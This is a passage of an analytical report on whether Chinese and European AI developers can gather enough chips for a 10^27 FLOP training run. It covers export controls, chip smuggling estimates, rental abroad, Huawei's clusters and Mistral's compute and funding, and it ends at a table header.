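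Far fewer chips arrived than were cleared for export. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* found that the licence records still marked these orders as "not shipped". In November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-volume imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several major Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. A company with only 10,000 H200s would need almost eight years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run.

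Nobody has published total deliveries, but Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $35,000, that would be about 70,000 to 96,000 chips, some of which may still be in Hong Kong. At the same prices, the 600,000 chips reportedly in storage would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or Reuters' two anonymous sources overstated the stock.

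Beijing told its AI companies in January to hold off buying H200s to protect China's own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. In July officials relented slightly, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for running finished models. Total approvals may be below 200,000. Beijing's reluctance now looks more like protection of Chinese chipmakers than a tactic to obtain better chips, because it continued after the United States offered the H200. McGuire had argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly such a tactic.

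On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. The chips already in Hong Kong would still be enough for two simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^27 FLOP each, if the reported number is right and Beijing let them in. No Chinese factory could add that much training capacity as quickly.

Chinese companies are also buying weaker products that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, but Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. It would then deliver 150,000 to 300,000 cards, starting in early 2027. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers rather than large clusters, and the buyers want it mainly for running finished models. The cards could still help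 with training indirectly by freeing better chips for it.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents combines two calculations, one based on how chips leave the legal supply chain and the other on how many are for sale inside China.

For the first, Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations. These came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of the total:

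- US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, to a front company that was sending them on to China.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter gives 1.1 million. But some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China. After allowing for this, Epoch AI's median estimate was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

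The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that each normally handled about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and that around 82% of smuggled chips passed through these sellers. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results of the two methods, which made the combined range narrower than either method's range. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range, because both methods depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

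Other estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reached a higher figure partly because it assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the more powerful generation after the H100. The three estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its second calculation.

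The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025 provides a more independent check on Epoch AI's total. If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, at the same price per unit of computing power as in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, it would come to about 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. That is around 30% of that total, which is plausible for one major route. But some of the gap could come from ordinary servers or from differences in how the two countries record goods in transit, and Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

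Enforcement seems to have reduced this trade. Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports after Washington threatened to restrict its chip supply, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Total smuggling may have fallen by less, because smugglers could have moved to other countries.

Prices also point to a shortage. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. At that price, enough H200s for a 10^27 FLOP run would cost about $33 billion if the run took 100 days, or about $12 billion if it took nine months.

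ByteDance could afford the smaller amount, but it would struggle to find a smuggler who could supply that much. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An order of 2,400 was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. The computing power moved in the alleged Supermicro scheme was enough for a nine-month run, but it went through a network of brokers rather than to one known developer. Universities buy on a far smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

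### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent the chips they were forbidden to buy. BIS had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped no hardware, software or technology to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). After the 2023 rules stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, many turned to data centres in Southeast Asia.

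In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases holding 15 hard drives each. They planned to train the model in Malaysia and fly home with it. Larger companies have longer-term arrangements. Tencent rents chips from Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, although most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore.

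Without the new rules, Chinese developers could have rented many more chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10% to 14% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and the same share of its estimated 2026 production would be 2.3 million to 3.3 million H100-equivalents. Not all of those chips would have served Chinese customers, but the forecast suggests that renting was on course to supply more computing power than Huawei.

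The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to a large amount of computing power. BIS measures computing power by total processing performance, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The limit is a total of 12 million, or about 750 H100s.

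A developer using 750 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, slightly less than DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3. At that rate, a 10^27 FLOP run would take more than a century. Splitting a large run among several sites would not avoid the rule, because the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A company could still rent fewer than 750 H100s at each of many unconnected sites, which would be useful for serving customers but not for one large training run.

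The rule also covers data centres that train models and then supply them to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Chips already installed abroad need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them for large Chinese customers. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now require licences too, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

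The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos users see, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This could let ByteDance keep some foreign capacity for TikTok, though not for training language models.

Operators that were already renting out more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will decide case by case, so the channel is not fully closed. The rule may also face a legal challenge, since BIS had previously urged Congress to give it this power by law, apparently because it believed it lacked that power.

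Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, but the new limit applies there too.

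Moonshot has also cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, $150 million would buy 50 million to 75 million H100-hours, or about 7% to 11% of a 10^27 FLOP run. If Moonshot had spent it all on training one model, that run could have used more compute than any known Chinese run.

Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has about 3 trillion parameters and was due in November, but the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Their effect on Zhipu is harder to isolate because the company was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had made distillation more difficult. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

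### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon write some of these restrictions into law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access, which could settle the doubts about BIS's authority.
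- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a tracking or inventory system that can reveal diversion to China.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools. Foreign suppliers such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, a softer version of an earlier proposal to ban such servicing.

The three measures will probably become law, because the defence bill has passed every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that on 3 December, before the last committee chairman's approval became public, the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

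The AI Overwatch Act would change little for the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. If Nvidia resumed shipments and Beijing accepted them, Chinese developers could still obtain large numbers of good training chips legally. The Chip Security Act could do more to limit smuggling if its tracking works and smugglers cannot disable it. Nvidia and other companies once called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud customers to install software that can locate its chips.

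### Do the controls hold China back?

McGuire argues that export controls are the main reason Chinese developers remain short of computing power. He calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. An equal split among Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent would have given each company 750,000 chips, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in under six weeks.

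Critics say the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Huang says the controls reduced Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, so its argument deserves some suspicion, but others make it too. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expects the new restrictions to accelerate the adoption of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

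The figures support McGuire on the size of the effect. Before the controls, China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. The same share of Nvidia's estimated production in 2026 would be 4.6 million to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, or five to seven times Huawei's output. A company with a tenth of those chips could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about two months. Without the controls, at least one Chinese company would probably have the hardware for such a run by now.

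But the controls have not stopped China as a whole from getting enough chips. The median estimate for smuggled chips and both estimates for rented ones are each well above the 290,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 100-day run. The controls have mainly made chips expensive and hard to gather in one place. In 2026, Beijing also kept out hundreds of thousands of H200s that Washington had licensed, so American policy explains only part of the shortage.

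The controls have increased demand for Chinese chips, as critics argue. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect Chinese developers to rely more on domestic suppliers, and Huawei's estimated output has nearly doubled in a year. But the supply of high-bandwidth memory, rather than demand, limits Huawei's output, so extra orders mostly raise prices until factories can expand. The added revenue could help pay for that expansion, but the benefit is likely to be much greater by 2030 than in 2027 or 2028.

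Selling more American chips might not slow Chinese chipmakers much. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and the H200 at times when Washington allowed them, and it would probably have continued to favour domestic chips under looser American rules.

For a 10^27 FLOP run in the next two years, the controls therefore hurt Chinese developers more than they help them. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they could get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Triolo considers 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs with performance close to that of leading Western developers.

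## Can Chinese developers put enough chips on one training run?

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 3% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for all Chinese companies in April 2026. A 10^27 FLOP run using all of Horinger's chips would take about a year at 40% utilisation. A developer cannot simply add chips from other sites, because pretraining works well only on chips with fast connections between them.

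During pretraining, each chip handles part of the model or part of the data, and the chips must keep combining their results before any of them can continue. A mixture-of-experts model adds traffic because its groups of parameters sit on different chips, and every token has to travel to the groups that process it. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) point out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that one slow or failed machine can delay thousands of others.

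The chips in a cluster also need compatible software and number formats. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, but a developer could not easily combine them with Huawei's Ascend chips in a single run. It could use the Cambricon chips for experiments and for serving customers, and keep a uniform set of Ascend chips for the main run.

Serving customers competes with training for the same hardware. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it suspended new subscriptions to save computing power for existing members, according to *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (Tom's Hardware).

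### Horinger as a test case

Work at Horinger began in October 2023. One building was operating by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August. Epoch AI estimates that the three hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power it could support, and inferred the chip counts from Huawei's sales.

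Epoch AI expects a fourth building to open in late December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028. The fifth can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950s, but Epoch AI assumes Huawei will fill 76% of that space, the reported rate for the surrounding district.

The table shows how long a 10^27 FLOP run would take if it used the whole site.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Days at 40% utilisation | Days at 30% | Days at 20% |
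|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 357 | 476 | 714 |
| Horinger, end of 2026 (forecast) | 104,000 | 278 | 371 | 556 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (forecast) | 141,000 | 205 | 274 | 410 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 20 | 26 | 39 |

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. This is consistent with the August version of Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which lists the Memphis site at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A newer Epoch AI figure of almost 1.5 million lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Horinger is now about as large as the world's largest site was in August 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then.

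By early 2028, the Horinger campus could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about nine months at 30% utilisation, if Huawei gave the entire campus to that run. Nine months is the longest a developer can take if it wants a competitive model. Three companies share Colossus 2, but a third of its chips could complete the same run in about 60 days at 40% utilisation.

The table may also overstate Horinger's capacity for a single training run. Its operating buildings are in two separate zones, and Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre whether or not a network connects them. The largest building has about 40,000 H100-equivalents and would need almost two years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run on its own at 40% utilisation. The 910C also lacks native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a developer at Horinger could not use that format to halve the training time, as a developer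 at Colossus 2 might.

### Other large Chinese sites

There may be a larger Chinese cluster that outsiders have not identified. In September 2026, Epoch AI's directory of data centres covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Most known Chinese sites are smaller than Horinger or still waiting for chips.

Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site in Hebei province with 169 megawatts of power capacity, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because Alibaba filled it with Nvidia's much weaker H20s. Huawei has a second campus at Wuhu in eastern China, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 151,000 H100-equivalents by December 2027.

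Zhipu has finished building a data centre of about one gigawatt that uses only Chinese chips, and part of it is running, according to one anonymous source who spoke to Bloomberg (reported by TechNode in July 2026). At Horinger's power use per H100-equivalent, a gigawatt of servers would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026, so Zhipu is very unlikely to have filled the site. The same source said that Zhipu has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs would take about ten years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run at 40% utilisation.

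DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia, which would hold at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, is also meant to reach gigawatt scale. But TechNode reports that DeepSeek wants the chips for answering users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them.

Other announcements give power capacity or planned purchases, which are weak evidence of how many chips are running. The energy company Envision (2026) opened a campus in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab in August and says the campus can grow beyond two gigawatts. In western China, local authorities have approved data centres for more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, about 80,500 of them at one site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. That site would match Horinger only if its owners could get the chips, which the United States restricts.

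The Chinese government is drafting a much larger programme. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) describes a five-year plan for a network of computing hubs. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. At least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers, so the pace of construction would depend heavily on Huawei's output.

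### How busy can developers keep Ascend chips?

Huawei engineers have reported the best-known utilisation figure for a large Ascend run. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Utilisation rose from 18.9% in an earlier configuration with about 4,000 chips to 30.0% after the engineers reorganised memory use and the traffic between chips.

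Other results fall above and below that figure. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports 19.1% utilisation for a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 Ascend 910Cs. The chips spent 31.4% of each training step waiting for data to move between them. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reached 34.2% when they trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further. They started at 11.7% with publicly available software settings, so better software alone almost tripled the useful work from the same chips.

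Low utilisation is common on Nvidia chips too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation in pretraining on Nvidia's B300, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower utilisation than models like Llama 3.1, which use all their parameters for every token. Ascend's disadvantage may therefore be smaller than a comparison with the usual 40% suggests.

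The Ascend figures leave out time lost to failures and restarts. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40% to 75% of the time. Multiplying Huawei's 30% by this range gives an overall utilisation of 12% to 22.5%. I expect an experienced team to reach the upper part of that range, so the 20% column is the most realistic one for Horinger.

At 20% utilisation, a nine-month run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 214,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 430,000 Ascend 950DTs. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Kimi K3's pretraining took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and that 50,000 950DTs could repeat it in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. Scaled up to 10^27 FLOP over nine months, their estimate implies a similar number, about 380,000 chips, with a range of 250,000 to 1.1 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

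### Linking thousands of weak chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them with fast connections. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, using 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to any other, even when all are sending at once. Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system links only 72 chips, at 900 gigabytes per second each, and the speed drops to 100 when data leaves the rack.

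A CloudMatrix has about 290 H100-equivalents, so even the smallest cluster that could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in nine months would need about 370 CloudMatrix systems. These would contain about 2.5 million optical modules, any of which could fail. Traffic between CloudMatrix systems also has to use a separate, slower network.

The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, or about 4,100 H100-equivalents. Huawei could not give every pair of chips a full-speed path at that size, so it arranged the network in levels. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight of these groups.

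This hierarchy makes the advertised speed harder to interpret. Huawei's figure works out to about 1 terabyte per second per chip, but Epoch AI explains that this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Developers can limit the delay by placing the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring chips. To estimate how much performance a large run would lose, outsiders would need the total speed between the two halves of the system, which Huawei has not published.

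Huawei has also designed a SuperCluster of 64 SuperPoDs, with a peak speed of 524 × 10^18 8-bit FLOP per second, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 265,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in 110 days at 40% utilisation or 220 days at 20%. One SuperCluster would need more than 524,000 950DT chips, which is more than Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

### CANN and the cost of switching

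CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program their chips. Huawei first released it in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it still years behind CUDA.

Work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows one reason switching to Ascend chips is hard. The model uses sparse attention, which saves arithmetic by looking up only selected parts of a long text. On Ascend chips, these operations took about a quarter of the computing time, mostly because the chips gathered scattered data while their arithmetic units sat idle. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the same units more than 90% busy. A developer that moves to Ascend may have to rewrite such operations or choose a different model design.

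This takes up skilled engineers' time, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts among the burdens that scarce computing power places on Chinese developers. The work could take less time in future, because the Ascend 950 supports the same basic programming model as CUDA and Huawei has released many parts of CANN as open-source software. Export controls also push more developers onto Ascend, where they will find faults that Huawei can then fix.

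### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run. Tom's Hardware lists unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software as the reported causes. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

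DeepSeek designed V4, released in preview in April 2026, to work well on Ascend, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of the training on Ascend chips, which could mean only the later stages. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its reinforcement learning, but that there is no evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them.

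The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can sustain a large training run comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company, which says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, and Meituan used more than 35 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

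Meituan did not name the chips, but it said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests the older 910B or something similar. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the run took about 33 days. Meituan reports that no training failure forced it to return to an earlier saved version of the model. That would be impressive on a cluster of this size, but outsiders cannot verify it.

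At that pace, 10^27 FLOP would take about nine years. A nine-month run would provide about eight times as much compute as LongCat 2.0 used, and reaching 10^27 FLOP in that time would still require a cluster about twelve times as powerful. Huawei's Pangu Ultra used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as LongCat 2.0, so the largest well-documented training runs on Chinese chips have used only about 1% of the target compute.

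Zhipu reportedly trained GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, entirely on Ascend, but *SLAI T-Rex* groups the earlier GLM-5 with models whose developers relied on Nvidia or Google hardware. Zhipu may have switched hardware between the two versions, or used Ascend only to continue training an existing model. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how China Telecom scaled models to a trillion parameters on Ascend clusters. These projects make another outright failure like R2 less likely, but none of them used a cluster of more than 100,000 chips.

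### Splitting a run among sites

Horinger and Wuhu could together have about 292,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If Huawei could use the two campuses as one cluster, it would finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about 100 days at 40% utilisation or 200 days at 20%. But the campuses are more than 1,000 kilometres apart and would have to exchange huge amounts of data.

If Chinese developers trained a model with 3 trillion parameters across multiple sites and exchanged a 16-bit update for each parameter, every exchange would move 6 terabytes in each direction. That would take 48 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second, while a training step in the *HyperParallel-FSDP* experiment took 7.5 seconds. The sites would need much faster links, or they would have to exchange updates less often, which can make training less effective.

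China has built a test network that could help developers split a training run across data centres. It spans about 2,000 kilometres and 40 cities, and its operators claim 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. That figure is weak evidence that the network could support a 10^27 FLOP run, because efficiency depends on how much data the sites exchange, and no Chinese developer is known to have trained a leading model on such a network.

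Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Separate copies of a model can generate attempts at different sites and send back only the results, while the main cluster periodically updates the parameters. A developer could pretrain at one large site and do much of the reinforcement learning at smaller ones. If pretraining made up half of a 10^27 FLOP run, Horinger's 2028 capacity could complete that half in about 205 days at 20% utilisation. This is the most plausible way for a Chinese developer to reach 10^27 FLOP without a single giant cluster.

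### Electricity

China can supply power for a large cluster more easily than the United States can. Chinese data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, according to *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), an account of a Financial Times report in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság. China has about 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in operation and another 50 under construction or announced, while the United States has 56 in operation.

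Chinese developers need some of that advantage to compensate for less efficient chips. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of server power per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 has 0.84. The Chinese site therefore needs about 2.5 times as much electricity to do the same work at equal utilisation.

Cheap electricity saves little on a single run compared with the cost of building the data centre. At 20% utilisation, the servers at Horinger would use about 2.9 terawatt-hours to reach 10^27 FLOP. That would cost around $155 million at the price in nearby Ulanqab, 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and about $350 million at Beijing's price of roughly 0.80 yuan. The difference is about 3% of what Horinger cost to build.

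A Chinese developer needs more chips before extra power can help it reach 10^27 FLOP. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. Heffernan still argues that energy will decide the contest between China and the United States, because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028. That shortage could slow the growth of the largest American clusters, but several already have enough power and chips for a run of this size.

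## What could European developers train?

European developers can legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, but their training runs have been no larger than China's. The largest published estimate of training compute for a European model is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fiftieth of 10^27. JUPITER, a German supercomputer and the most powerful public machine in Europe, would need more than three years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run.

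The main obstacles to a 10^27 FLOP training run by a European developer are money and the time it takes to buy chips and get them running. European companies and governments have announced enough computing power for such a run, but most of it is still only planned, and its owners intend to share it among many users.

### Mistral's training runs

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, trains the largest European language models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that its first two flagship models, both released in 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP (Mistral Large) and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (Mistral Large 2) to train. Mistral discloses nothing about its training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from its chips.

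Mistral trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs. If the run lasted 60 to 90 days at 30% to 40% utilisation, it took between 5 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Large 4 followed in October 2026, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Mistral used 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, reports that training took two months and about 10 megawatts of power. At 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip in 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster comes to 9,500 H100-equivalents, which gives:

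- 60 days at 20% utilisation: 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP
- 60 days at 40% utilisation: 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The inputs are a little uncertain. Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, writes that Mistral did not specify how long the run took, and that each of the 3,800 chips combines two graphics processors. Counting two processors per chip would double the estimates, but the power figure makes this unlikely. The cluster would then have 19,000 H100-equivalents and use only about 0.5 kilowatts for each, well below the 0.84 at SpaceX's much newer Colossus 2. Large 4 therefore probably took no more compute than Large 2 did two years earlier.

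Mistral kept improving Large 4 with very little extra compute. During reinforcement learning, the model generated 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral trained on just under half of them. At 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on one, that is about 8 × 10^21 FLOP a day. Mistral continued for three more weeks before it released the parameters, which at that rate would have added only 1% to 2% to the total. This simple formula undercounts the compute used on long attempts, but even if the true figure were five times higher, the extra compute would be less than a tenth of the total. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, rose from 28% to 41% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

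The Large 4 cluster would take more than eight years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run at 40% utilisation. The run would also need a model with far more than 49 billion active parameters, because using that much compute to pretrain a model of that size would take 3.4 quadrillion tokens.

### Money, customers and the wait for chips

Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, says the Large 4 cluster is two to three times smaller than those of most Chinese laboratories. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral bought the cluster's chips with its Series B funding, raised in June 2024. The computing power it bought with its Series C funding, raised in September 2025, was still a few weeks from delivery in October 2026. If chips bought with the next round take as long to arrive, Mistral will have them around the end of 2027.

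The Series D raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) in September 2026 and valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. The round is small by American standards. By March 2026 Mistral had raised $2.9 billion, compared with $180 billion for OpenAI and $59 billion for Anthropic, according to XYZ's *Francuski startup AI Mistral zdobył 830 milionów dolarów finansowania dłużnego*.

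Mistral has raised a little over $6 billion from investors in total, barely enough to buy the cheapest cluster that could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in nine months. Renting the chips instead would cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, or 40% to 60% of its Series D. Mistral could afford that once, but it would have little left for the experiments that make a large run worth attempting.

Revenue is growing fast enough to change this within a few years. Mistral's annualised revenue rose from $20 million to more than $400 million in the year to February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. Dagens PS's *Rekord* reports that the company expects to pass $1 billion by the end of 2026. That is about the same as Moonshot's revenue and a sixty-fifth of Anthropic's.

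Mistral's customers give it another reason to keep its models small. Many are banks, manufacturers and public bodies that want to run models on their own servers, and a compressed version of Large 4 fits on four Nvidia chips. A model pretrained with 10^27 FLOP on 50 trillion tokens would have about 3.3 trillion active parameters, nearly 70 times as many as Large 4, and few of these customers could host it. Mistral could distil it into smaller models, but it would have to pay for the large run first.

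### Mistral's data centres

The table assumes that all the capacity is used for one run, at 40% utilisation. It counts a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s and a Rubin as 4, both in 16-bit arithmetic, and assumes Rubin chips at Borlänge. The last two rows include the earlier sites and assume the same computing power per megawatt as at Bruyères-le-Châtel and Borlänge.

| Capacity | Status in December 2026 | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
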